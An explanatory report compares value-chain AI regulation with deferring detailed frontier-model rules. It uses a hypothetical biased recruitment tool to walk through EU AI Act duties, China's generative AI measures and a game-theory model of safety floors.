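# Regulating the whole AI value chain, or deferring prescriptive rules until frontier risks can be measured

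## The two strategies and the terms they use

Usually, one company trains a large artificial intelligence (AI) model, others build products on it, and businesses and public bodies use those products on customers, patients or job applicants. Governments that want to regulate AI have to decide which of these organisations should carry legal duties, and when to write detailed rules for the most capable models, whose abilities even their developers do not fully know before testing. One approach, the *value-chain strategy*, gives duties to every organisation from the model's developer to the one that uses the product. The other, the *deferral strategy*, invests first in the ability to test the most capable models and delays detailed rules for them until someone can identify and evaluate their risks.

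### One recruitment tool, three firms

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), a government reply to a public consultation, describes a hypothetical AI value chain. An accountancy firm buys an off-the-shelf recruitment tool that shortlists candidates from their application forms. A British software company built the tool on a powerful general-purpose model from a company abroad, which had trained the model on biased historical employment data. The tool rejects Ms Smith, who is clearly suited to the job. She files a discrimination claim, and the investigation finds that the tool discriminates. The accountancy firm had no involvement with the training data, but the law commonly places liability on the last organisation in the chain.

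The three firms are links in an *AI value chain*, the sequence of firms that supply data and computing, build a model, adapt it, put it into a product and use that product. The company abroad is the *upstream developer*, because it trained the original model. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, calls it the provider of the model. The software company is a *downstream developer*, a firm that modifies someone else's model or builds a product on it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) splits this group into fine-tuners and integrators. The accountancy firm is the *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Ms Smith has no role in the chain, but the duties are meant to protect her.

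The official British and European definitions of "deployer" differ. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online copy of the AI Act's definitions, defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for anything other than personal purposes, so only the accountancy firm qualifies. The British glossary also counts anyone who supplies an AI application to provide a service to an end user, so the software company might qualify too.

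Real chains are also more complicated than three firms in a row. Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, list seven arrangements, from a warehouse company that builds a task-allocation system for its own staff to products that combine models from several developers. Attard-Frost and Widder (2024), in *The Ethics of AI Value Chains*, also include the energy, water and minerals that computing requires. Neither the EU nor the Canadian drafts they examined set requirements on hardware, so in practice "the whole chain" meant its software.

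A *general-purpose AI model* can do many different tasks and be built into many products. *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023) reports that by early 2023 more than 600 applications ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, with over 100 intended purposes. A flaw in such a model can affect products used in a hospital and a hiring office at the same time.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. The British government uses a relative test of this kind, as does the AI Act, under the name "high-impact capabilities". *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a frontier model as one that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the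 paper's proposed rules would apply before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper acknowledges that this definition is too imprecise for regulation. The relative test is easier to apply, but it always covers some models, whether or not they are dangerous. Ms Smith's complaint doesn't depend on either definition, because a mediocre model trained on the same data could also have rejected her.

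The remaining terms describe types of rules. A *prescriptive rule* specifies the safety measure a firm must take or the limit it must respect. A *process rule* requires a firm to document, test, report or undergo an audit, but lets it choose its own safety measures. For the software company, a prescriptive rule might cap the difference in shortlisting rates between men and women, while a process rule might require a yearly bias audit. For the upstream developer, a prescriptive rule might forbid the release of any model that completes a given network attack in testing, while a process rule might require the developer to run the test and report the result. The distinction is less clear when a law tells firms to "mitigate" a risk and leaves them to work out how.

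### How the dispute began

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft assumed that AI systems pass directly from one provider to users and, as Engler and Renda pointed out, did not mention general-purpose models. Its heaviest duties applied to systems intended for high-risk purposes, including employment. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so its developer would almost always have escaped these duties. In the recruitment case, the software company would have had to meet them, even though it might have had access to the underlying model only through the developer's online interface and been unable to examine it directly.

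Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the EU's member states had already considered two opposite approaches to general-purpose AI systems in the Council. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency proposed stating explicitly that putting such a system on the market triggers no duties. In May 2022 the French presidency proposed that developers have their own duties on risk management, data governance and documentation whenever a high-risk product might use their systems. The issue became more urgent after ChatGPT's release, as the models spread into ordinary software within months. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments that also covered generative foundation models. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, describe the outcome as a parallel regime, with training-compute thresholds, alongside the original rules on uses.

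People also disagreed about when to regulate the same models. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, even after release, and that rules for particular sectors would probably fail to cover some of the most severe risks. They wanted safety standards, reporting to regulators and enforcement, possibly with licences. That October, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said the UK would not rush to regulate. His government instead set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test the most advanced models, because it saw the state's lack of knowledge as the first problem to solve.

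### Each strategy at its strongest

Under the value-chain strategy, duties should follow control and knowledge. Küspert and colleagues explain that the upstream developer designs and trains the model and decides how to release it, while the downstream developer chooses the use and the data for fine-tuning. In the recruitment case, only the company abroad could have cleaned the original training data. The software company was best placed to test the finished tool before selling it, and the accountancy firm is the one that can notice good applicants disappearing. A law that bound only one of them would hold that company responsible for things it cannot see or change. Engler and Renda found several arrangements in which neither of two firms could, alone, fully evaluate and alter a system to comply. Even the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which argued against early binding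 measures, accepted that the organisations using these systems may be badly placed to identify or reduce the risks.

The deferral strategy starts from a different problem. Detailed rules need a specific target, and on this view nobody can yet say reliably which dangerous capabilities a frontier model has, how much they add to what people could already do, or which safeguards would hold. A legislature that set detailed limits under those conditions would be guessing. The Department warned that binding measures introduced too soon could fail to address the risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. In the same document, it said it expected every country to legislate once understanding of the risks had matured. The strategy therefore supports regulation but puts testing before limits, so its success depends on the quality of the testing.

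The value-chain strategy determines who has duties, while the deferral strategy determines when legislators set detailed duties for frontier models, so a government can adopt both. It could now require documentation from the company abroad, a bias audit from the software company and human review of rejections from the accountancy firm. It could delay limits on a frontier model's cyber capabilities until a *trigger*, a finding or event that the law names in advance, brings them into effect. The argument for waiting doesn't justify delay in Ms Smith's case, because researchers and courts have measured discrimination in hiring for decades.

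### Where four jurisdictions stand

Sorting laws by both questions gives four positions. "Detailed rules" here means AI-specific rules that go beyond reporting and audit.

| | Detailed rules now | Detailed rules later |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors covered | None of the four. Licences for frontier developers alone would fit here. | UK: binding duties for a few frontier developers once the risks are clearer.<br>US states: safety plans and incident reports from large frontier developers in California and New York. |
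| Many actors covered | EU: duties for model providers, system providers and deployers.<br>China: content and security rules for AI services, their technical suppliers and their users. | None of the four. Process rules along the chain, with limits on frontier models after a trigger, would fit here. |

The placements are rough. The EU has fixed detailed duties for high-risk uses, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, delayed the start of those duties. The Act's demands on frontier developers lean towards testing, documentation and reporting, so on those demands alone the EU sits closer to the bottom right. American states also differ in their approaches. Colorado's 2024 act, as first passed, covered both developers and deployers of tools for decisions such as hiring.

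The UK is the hardest to place because its position is shifting. In October 2026 the law firm TLT (2026) still saw policymakers preferring practical tools to prescriptive AI law. That month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the announcement contained no new power, timetable or duty on developers. The government then tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such powers suit the deferral strategy well because they produce evidence before anyone writes limits.

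The UK still lacked statutory powers for access to models in November, when the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed this among ten gaps. On 1 December, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out four guardrails for international agreement and asked companies to be transparent and to work with the AI Security Institute, both of which remain voluntary for now.

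### Where the strategies conflict

The two strategies conflict directly over the frontier developer, which is the first model-building link in the value chain and the firm whose detailed duties the deferral strategy would postpone. Exempting it would shift the burden to companies further down the chain. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that under the government's 2024 response, existing regulators would struggle to reach the relevant actors and smaller companies could bear an undue share of the regulation. But a law that imposes detailed limits on the frontier developer now may set the wrong ones.

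The disagreement shrinks, though, when each duty is considered separately. Legislators could require the company abroad to disclose what employment data went into its model without waiting for better tests. The case for waiting is strong for a duty to keep a model below some level of cyber capability, because that duty needs an agreed test and an agreed limit. The hard cases lie in between. For instance, a regulator's power to stop a release needs no fixed limit in the statute, but somebody still has to judge when the evidence justifies using it.

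Governments have limited money and attention, so a bill on hiring tools and credit scoring competes with a bill on frontier models for drafting and committee time. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the British government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Most of the ten gaps listed by the Commons committee concern the conduct of frontier developers, including inside their own laboratories. The ninth, liability and redress, is the most relevant to Ms Smith.

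Governments face the same choice with expert staff. Few people can judge whether a model is able to break into a network, and a state can gather them in one testing institute or spread them across the regulators for employment, finance and health. In 2024 the British government gave its regulators £10 million to build AI skills in all their fields and put its frontier expertise in a separate institute. A value-chain law needs expertise in many offices. The deferral strategy can manage with a small expert body, but that body needs access to the models. The UK's institute has not always had that access. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US from such models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, and the institute had only resumed its tests by October 2026.

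## How a value-chain law divides duties

The EU's AI Act is the most complete working example of a value-chain law. The recruitment case comes from a British document, but if the accountancy firm hired in the EU and both developers sold there, the Act would cover all three companies, each according to its role. A company that trained the model, built the tool and used it on its own applicants would have all three sets of duties.

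The shortlisting tool counts as high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes software that filters job applications. The underlying model has no fixed purpose and does not count as high-risk. The company abroad therefore has different duties from the software company, and fewer of them.

### What the model's developer must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for providers of general-purpose models. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including evaluation results, and give it to regulators on request. It must offer separate documentation to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders who have formally reserved their rights. It must also publish a summary of the model's training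 content, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers.

In the recruitment case, the documentation for other companies is the most useful of these. It has to give the software company "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable the company to meet its own duties. *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)*, on ai-act-law.eu, lists the minimum contents, starting with the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into and the developer's acceptable-use policy. It also requires the type and origin of the training data and an account of how the developer curated it. For the regulators' file, Annex XI adds any methods the developer had for detecting bias. The AI Office could therefore find out how the company abroad had checked its old employment records for bias, while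 the software company might have to ask.

None of this obliges the company abroad to remove the bias. Article 53 does not require developers to adopt data governance and risk-mitigation measures before release, although Teichmann writes that it does. The European Parliament's 2023 amendments came much closer to imposing such a duty. Pi (2024) recounts in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance* that they listed nine obligations for providers of foundation models, including a duty to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks during development. Pi's examples of risks that a developer already knows about are bias and poor representation in the training data, which is what went wrong for Ms Smith. The final Act kept a duty to reduce risks only for the most capable models.

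Those are the models with "systemic risk". *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes this as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, because of either the model's reach or harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer knows roughly how much computing it has used, so it can tell whether a model has passed this threshold before anyone tests it.

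Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four more duties that then apply. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, monitor and report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

These probably wouldn't have helped Ms Smith, even if the model in her case was large enough. The definition does mention fundamental rights, and a biased model can affect applicants to hundreds of employers at once. But the risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a much weaker model could have learned the same prejudice from the same records.

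Developers that publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary. If the software company used such a model, it could inspect the parameters but might receive no explanation of how the developer made the model.

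### How the Code of Practice fills in the detail

Phrases such as "a good understanding" can be read in many ways. The EU plans to settle many of these questions with *harmonised standards*, which are technical standards that the Commission requests. Firms that follow them are presumed to comply with the law. Until such standards exist for general-purpose models, developers can rely on a code of practice. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the code as a bridge between the start of the duties and the arrival of the standards.

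Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, on which a developer can record the information required by Article 53. The copyright chapter offers practical ways to draw up the required policy. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers with systemic-risk models. Under it, each developer writes a framework explaining how it will assess its models and how much risk it will accept, then reports to the AI Office on each model. Most of this chapter consists of process rules because the developer itself sets the acceptable level of risk.

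Signing the EU code of practice is voluntary. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, down from some 26 companies that Kroet (2025) reported among the first to sign. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. No large Chinese developer, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, appears on the list. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that Meta declined to sign and that signatories could expect less scrutiny from regulators.

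A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show the Commission some other adequate way of meeting them. For the software company, the difference is mainly practical. A supplier that has signed the transparency chapter will probably have filled in the standard form, while another may send something harder to compare.

### What the tool's builder must do

The software company has the longest list of duties. Articles 8 to 17 require it to control the risks of its tool throughout the tool's life, and Article 43 requires it to assess the tool against those requirements before selling it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that fine-tunes the model doesn't automatically take on the duties of a model provider.

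Article 9 requires continuous risk management. The company has to identify and reduce the risks that arise when employers use the tool as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways, such as unfair rejection. Article 10 requires the data for training, validation and testing to be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, and the company has to look for bias and correct it. It can examine its own test data, but its checks are limited because the company abroad holds the old employment records.

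The company can still test the finished tool. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that a system provider can in principle measure performance without help from its suppliers. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the technical documentation has to state how accurate the tool is for the specific groups of people on whom employers will use it. Such a test could have exposed the problem before Ms Smith applied. But if the company treats past hiring decisions as the correct answers, a tool that repeats old discrimination will look accurate.

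Finding the bias is also easier than fixing it. The software company can't clean the original records, so it would have to adjust the tool's scores, train the model further on better data or switch to another supplier. Information from the company abroad would help it decide which option was likely to work.

The remaining requirements prepare the tool for its user. Article 12 requires automatic logs, so that people can later reconstruct what the tool did. Article 13, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers*, requires the company to supply instructions and make the tool transparent enough for an employer to interpret its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the tool, for example by showing a recruiter the rejected applications and letting her reverse a rejection. Article 17 requires a quality management system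 for the company's own procedures.

According to the Article 16 list in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the company must sign an EU declaration after the conformity assessment, attach the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods, and register the tool. For recruitment tools, the company carries out this assessment itself, using the internal-control procedure in Annex VI. No outside body has to examine the tool before it goes on sale, so a weak test may go unnoticed until people start using the tool. Articles 72 and 73 therefore require the company to collect evidence after the sale on how the tool performs in use, report serious incidents to the national authority and investigate them.

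### What the employer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the accountancy firm to follow the tool's instructions and assign oversight to a competent person with the training, authority and support to do the job. For recruitment tools, these duties start on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The firm must make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, and it must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Before using the tool in the workplace, it must inform workers' representatives and the workers affected.

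The accountancy firm also has to tell applicants like Ms Smith when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them. Without that notice, she might never have known that software had read her application. Article 86 separately lets someone in her position ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision.

The firm must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in hiring could qualify.

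But Article 26 doesn't require the firm to audit the tool for bias. Teichmann argues that an employer should foresee discrimination in hiring and "must check for relevant biases", which is good advice but goes beyond the text. The employer has to monitor the tool on the basis of the provider's instructions. If the software company tells its customers to compare shortlisting rates for men and women every quarter, they have to do it, but many won't if this isn't in the instructions. The Act also requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system, but this applies mainly to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance, and not to an ordinary accountancy firm hiring its own staff.

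Whatever instructions it receives, a small employer that hires six people a year may also see too few unexpected rejections to notice a pattern. The software company could detect a pattern across all its customers, but only if they send their results back. Some customers may not realise that they have a role. A practitioner writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies preparing for Article 26 often dismiss the work as "the vendor's job".

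### How information moves between the firms

Each of the three companies knows things that the others need. Schnurr borrows the term "accountability horizon" from Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues to describe how little of the chain a single firm can see. The table shows the main facts in the recruitment case and how they are supposed to reach the companies that need them.

| Fact | Who has it | Who needs it | What carries it |
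|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and treatment of the employment records | Company abroad | Software company | Model documentation and public summary (Article 53); further details by contract (Article 25) |
| Updates to the model and newly discovered faults | Company abroad | Software company | Updated documentation (Article 53); notices under the contract (Article 25) |
| The tool's accuracy, limits and need for oversight | Software company | Accountancy firm | Instructions for use (Article 13) |
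| Patterns in rejections, and cases where recruiters overruled the tool | Accountancy firm | Software company | Monitoring results and incident notices (Articles 26 and 72) |
| The use of software in the decision | Accountancy firm | Ms Smith | Notice to applicants (Article 26) |

The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the contract in the first two rows. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. In July 2026 the EU amended this provision to name AI models among those components. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts.

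The same amendments spelled out what a supplier must do when somebody else turns its ordinary product into a high-risk one. If the accountancy firm had no recruitment tool and used a general chatbot to sort applications, the firm would become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker would then have to give the firm sufficient technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. The maker can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Article 25 has no comparable list for the software company's contract with the company abroad, so the two have to negotiate one.

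Schnurr suggests what such a list might contain. To support data governance, a supplier could disclose the general content of its data, its quality checks, any correction for bias, known gaps and the results of bias assessments. The software company would have learned most of what it needed to know about the employment records from these disclosures. To support accuracy, the supplier could explain how performance varies between settings and what tends to worsen it. These are proposals, though, and a developer with many customers may refuse to discuss them with a small one.

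Suppliers do have reasons to withhold information, because test results can help competitors and descriptions of security weaknesses can help attackers. Schnurr proposes that suppliers publish harmless information, share sensitive details under a confidentiality agreement, and send the most sensitive material to a regulator or trusted third party. Article 25 gives no independent legal basis for sending material to a regulator or third party, because the supplier owes the information to the system provider. Schnurr also distinguishes information that suppliers should send unprompted from information that customers should request. For example, the supplier should tell the software company when the model changes, since the company can't ask about an update it hasn't heard of, but the company should request logs relating to Ms Smith's application.

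Suppliers also need some protection from unlimited requests for information. Schnurr reads Article 25 as covering only information that a provider needs to meet a specific legal duty. He suggests that providers should be entitled to more information when a component has more influence on the system's risks. A model that ranks job applicants shapes nearly everything the tool does, so the software company could ask for much more information about it than about a service that converts application forms into plain text.

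The arrangement becomes less reliable when more companies are in between. The software company might rent the model through a cloud service and have no contract with the company abroad. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence, might consult a web search service while it runs, and the search company would not know it was helping to assess job applicants. Article 25 mentions only agreements between the provider of the high-risk system and its suppliers. If it required a separate agreement with every company upstream, the software company would first have to find them all.

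Schnurr therefore prefers to pass information along existing contracts. The software company would ask the cloud service, which would ask the company abroad. Only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would have duties under Article 25. This is more practical, but each company in the middle can delay or trim what it passes on. Schnurr also accepts that the article largely leaves undefined what companies further up owe one another. The think tank CERRE published his paper in a series that received support or input from several of its members, including Apple and Microsoft. Large suppliers would benefit from the narrower reading, although the practical problem he describes is real.

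Article 53 requires the company abroad to make its basic documentation available to anyone who intends to build the model into a system, even if the two have no contract. The cloud customer can therefore still get that documentation, but it would depend on the chain of contracts linking it to the company for bias test results or for an engineer to answer its questions.

The law does less to pass information back up the chain. Article 26 requires the accountancy firm to report an incident to the software company and the authorities, but not to the company abroad. Article 73 requires the software company to cooperate with the authorities during an investigation. As Schnurr points out, it doesn't require the companies in the chain to cooperate with each other, so any help has to come through Article 25. If the software company uses the model through an online interface, it typically can't see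 the logs at the model's end.

So the company abroad might not hear about Ms Smith for months, while other recruitment tools on the same model keep rejecting people like her. Schnurr proposes that suppliers tell their customers about incidents in other products that use the same component. He also suggests a shared industry database, like those in aviation and cybersecurity. Either would help the next applicant more than notifying only the software company.

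### Why these firms received these duties

The European Commission's *Recital 101* justifies the Act's regulation of model developers on the grounds that one model may form the basis for a range of other systems, whose providers need to understand it. Teichmann explains the wider division of duties by the principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability.

The whole value-chain strategy is based on control, meaning that a company should answer for what it can change. On this principle alone, the company abroad should have the first duty to deal with the biased records, because it chose them. But the Act requires only documentation from that company, unless the model has systemic risk. The Act follows the principle more closely with the software company, which decided how the tool would turn the model's output into a shortlist, and with the accountancy firm, which decides whether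 a person looks at the rejected applications.

Foreseeability partly justifies that choice. The company abroad could foresee in general that a model trained on old hiring decisions might repeat them, but not every product its customers would build. The software company knew from the start that its tool would assess job applicants. This is a good reason to begin the high-risk duties with the software company, though it does less to excuse a developer that knowingly trains on employment records.

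Teichmann compares the principle of benefit to "polluter pays". Both developers earn money from the product, and the accountancy firm saves its recruiters' time, so each should spend some of the gain on preventing harm. This explains why the employer should still have duties after buying a tool with a CE mark. But the principle is little help in deciding which company should do what, because the one that profits most may not be the one that can find the fault.

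Capability depends on expertise, money and access. The company abroad probably has the specialists and computing power to retrain a model, the software company has the finished tool to test, and the accountancy firm knows the job well enough to judge a shortlist. But the Act assigns duties mainly by role, and companies in the same role can differ greatly in capability. A five-person start-up that sells a recruitment tool is a system provider, just like a large software company, though the Act makes concessions to small businesses.

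Teichmann concludes that the framework burdens no actor with tasks beyond its reach and lets none evade responsibility. The software company's trouble with the employment records and the arrangements in which Engler and Renda found that neither firm could comply alone don't support the first claim. In effect, the Act requires the upstream developer to explain its model and leaves the downstream developer to deal with the consequences. That can work if the explanation is good and the downstream developer can switch to a better model, but it works badly if there are only a few suitable models and their developers all disclose the minimum.

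### China's single "provider"

China's Provisional Administrative Measures of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, divide duties much less clearly. They introduced the notion of a foundation model, but Pi faults them for using the general word "provider" for both the companies that build such models and those that put them into products. Article 4 requires measures against discrimination during algorithm design, training data selection, model development and service provision. An app company that connects to another company's model through an online interface also counts as a provider, even though it has no access to the training data.

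The Measures cover services to the public, so they might not cover a tool that the software company sells only to employers. If they did apply, the software company would have to prevent discrimination in employment records it had never seen. A regulator could not determine from the word "provider" whether to begin with the software company or its supplier.

Chinese regulators had already made this distinction in their rules on "deep synthesis", the generation or alteration of text, images, audio and video by AI. Those rules took effect in January 2023 and separated service providers from technical supporters. Pi wants future Chinese law to restore the separation, with different duties for upstream model providers and the companies that adapt or deploy their models. Those companies would pass problems reported by users to the model's developer, which would correct them.

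Under the uniform duty, a model developer that offers a service to the public, including through an online interface, must act against discrimination when it selects its training data. Pi doesn't discuss this advantage over Article 53 of the EU's Act, which contains no such duty. The Chinese text is therefore stricter about the source of Ms Smith's problem, although Pi notes that the final version turned the draft's mandatory rules on training data into guidelines.

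China's later rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, do separate several roles. Services that generate content must label it, platforms that spread it must check for labels, and app stores and users have their own duties. But these rules deal with labels, and don't set out how a model's developer and the company that builds on the model divide the 2023 duty to prevent discrimination.

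## Incentives and liability when only one link is regulated

The AI Act requires the company abroad to explain its model but leaves the software company to do most of the work of making the recruitment tool safe. This division may make the model itself less safe, because a developer has less reason to fix faults that its customers have to fix. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do, to study this problem. They found that a weak rule for the downstream developer alone can leave a product less safe than no rule at all.

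### How the game works

The game has two firms. The upstream developer builds a general-purpose model, and the downstream developer adapts it for a particular market. A regulator can set a floor, meaning a minimum level of safety, for either firm or both. The upstream floor applies to the model when it leaves the first firm, and the downstream floor applies to the finished product. The game then runs in this order:

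1. The regulator announces the floors.
2. The firms agree how to split the product's revenue. (A revised version of the paper, from June 2025, fixes the split in advance in its basic game.)
3. The upstream developer decides how much safety to build into the model, or drops out.
4. The downstream developer sees the result and decides how much safety to add, or drops out.
5. The firms sell the product and divide the revenue. If either has dropped out, both earn nothing.

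In the simplest version, safety is the product's only quality and customers pay more for a safer product. Let *u* be the safety of the model, *f* the safety of the finished product and *s* the upstream developer's share of the revenue. The profits are:

- Upstream profit = *s* × *r* × *f* − *c*₀ × *u*²
- Downstream profit = (1 − *s*) × *r* × *f* − *c*₁ × (*f* − *u*)²

The revenue per unit of safety is *r*, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ determine how expensive safety is for each firm. The squares make each extra unit of safety cost more than the last. Each firm pays the whole cost of the safety it adds but receives only part of the resulting revenue.

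### A floor that lowers safety

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the downstream developer adds 0.25 units of safety to whatever it receives, because beyond that point its costs rise faster than its half of the revenue. The upstream developer makes the same calculation and also provides 0.25. The finished product has a safety level of 0.50, and each firm earns a profit of about 0.188.

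Now the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.40 for the finished product. The product is already safer than that, but the floor still changes what the upstream developer gains from spending on safety. Before, any safety it added to the model made the finished product safer by the same amount and brought in more revenue. Under the floor, if it supplies a model with a safety level below 0.15, the downstream developer has to bring the product up to exactly 0.40. Within that range, extra spending by the upstream developer only saves the downstream developer money, so its best choice there is to spend nothing.

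If the upstream developer keeps providing 0.25, the product stays at 0.50 and the developer's profit stays at about 0.188. If it provides nothing, the product falls to 0.40, but the developer's profit rises to 0.20 because it receives half the revenue and has no costs. It therefore provides nothing. The downstream developer now pays for all the safety and its profit falls to 0.04, which is still better than dropping out.

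The same formulas show what happens under other rules.

| Rule | Safety from upstream | Safety added downstream | Safety of product | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Product must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Model must reach 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
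| Model must reach 0.50 and product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, a downstream floor below 0.375 changes nothing, and one between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe. At 0.50 the product is as safe as before, but the downstream developer provides all of the safety. A higher floor improves safety, although the upstream developer contributes only enough to stop its customer from dropping out. If the floor rises above 2, nobody makes the product.

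A floor for the upstream developer alone avoids the problem because that firm can't pass its duty on. The downstream developer still finds it profitable to add its usual 0.25. Regulating both firms can also work, but a very low floor upstream isn't enough. If the product must reach 0.40 and the model only 0.05, the upstream developer still gains by cutting back to the minimum. If the model must reach 0.15, cutting back is no longer profitable, and the developer returns to the 0.25 it would have provided without regulation.

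The last row of the table is Laufer and colleagues' own example of a rule that helps everyone. Both firms would earn more if both invested more, but the downstream developer moves last and would profit from breaking a promise to invest more. The upstream developer knows this, so it also invests less. Floors for both firms make the promise credible, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

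The firms might also respond to a downstream floor by renegotiating their shares. In another of the paper's examples, the product must reach a safety level of 0.49, and the firms choose the split that maximises their combined profit. The upstream developer's share rises from 50% to almost 88%. Its investment barely changes, from 0.25 to 0.245, and safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. But the downstream developer, which is the regulated firm, loses all its profit.

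### What the model can and cannot show

Laufer and colleagues proved that, in the simple game with these cost curves, some downstream floor will backfire whenever both firms receive a share of the revenue. They also proved that some pair of slightly higher floors will benefit both firms. In the June revision, they proved that some downstream floor will also backfire in a fuller game, in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety, whenever both firms would have invested in both qualities without regulation. Backfiring occurred under each of the three methods of bargaining over revenue that they tried.

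If customers paid nothing for safety and neither firm provided any without regulation, a weak floor would have no investment to reduce. An employer that can't detect bias in a recruitment tool may not pay extra for a fairer one, so the tool's developers might have little voluntary effort to withdraw. The danger is greater for qualities that customers already notice and pay for, such as reliability.

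The model also assumes that the downstream developer can make up for whatever the upstream developer leaves out, but the software company can't fully correct for the biased employment records. If it couldn't meet a strict bias limit with the existing AI model, it would have to find another supplier or abandon the product. The company abroad might then improve its AI model to keep the customer, depending on how much it earns from recruitment tools.

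The proofs cover one firm at each level, whereas real upstream developers have many customers in different fields. The June revision includes an illustration with three downstream developers, serving healthcare, law and finance, in which a common floor made all three products less safe. Laufer and colleagues left open how competition would change the result. A model developer that cut its safety work might lose customers to a rival, particularly if buyers could compare the two models first.

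The firms in the game also know exactly how safe the model is, and they always comply with the floor because the penalties are strict. In the recruitment case, the software company may not know what is wrong with the model, and it assesses its own compliance before selling the tool. The game also leaves out the possibility that adapting a model makes it less safe. The paper notes that fine-tuning can weaken a model's existing safeguards, so more downstream work does not always make the product safer.

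Laufer acknowledged some of these limits in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, written after the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper. He explained that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. Researchers would need to know what model developers spend on safety before and after their customers' duties begin to find out whether the AI Act has this effect. The theory gives legislators a good reason to check, and to avoid setting a low safety standard downstream with none upstream, but it can't be used to predict how large the effect would be.

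The Act's documentation duties set no minimum level of safety for an ordinary general-purpose model, so its developer could still cut back. But they might help a customer notice this and choose another supplier, a form of pressure that the game leaves out.
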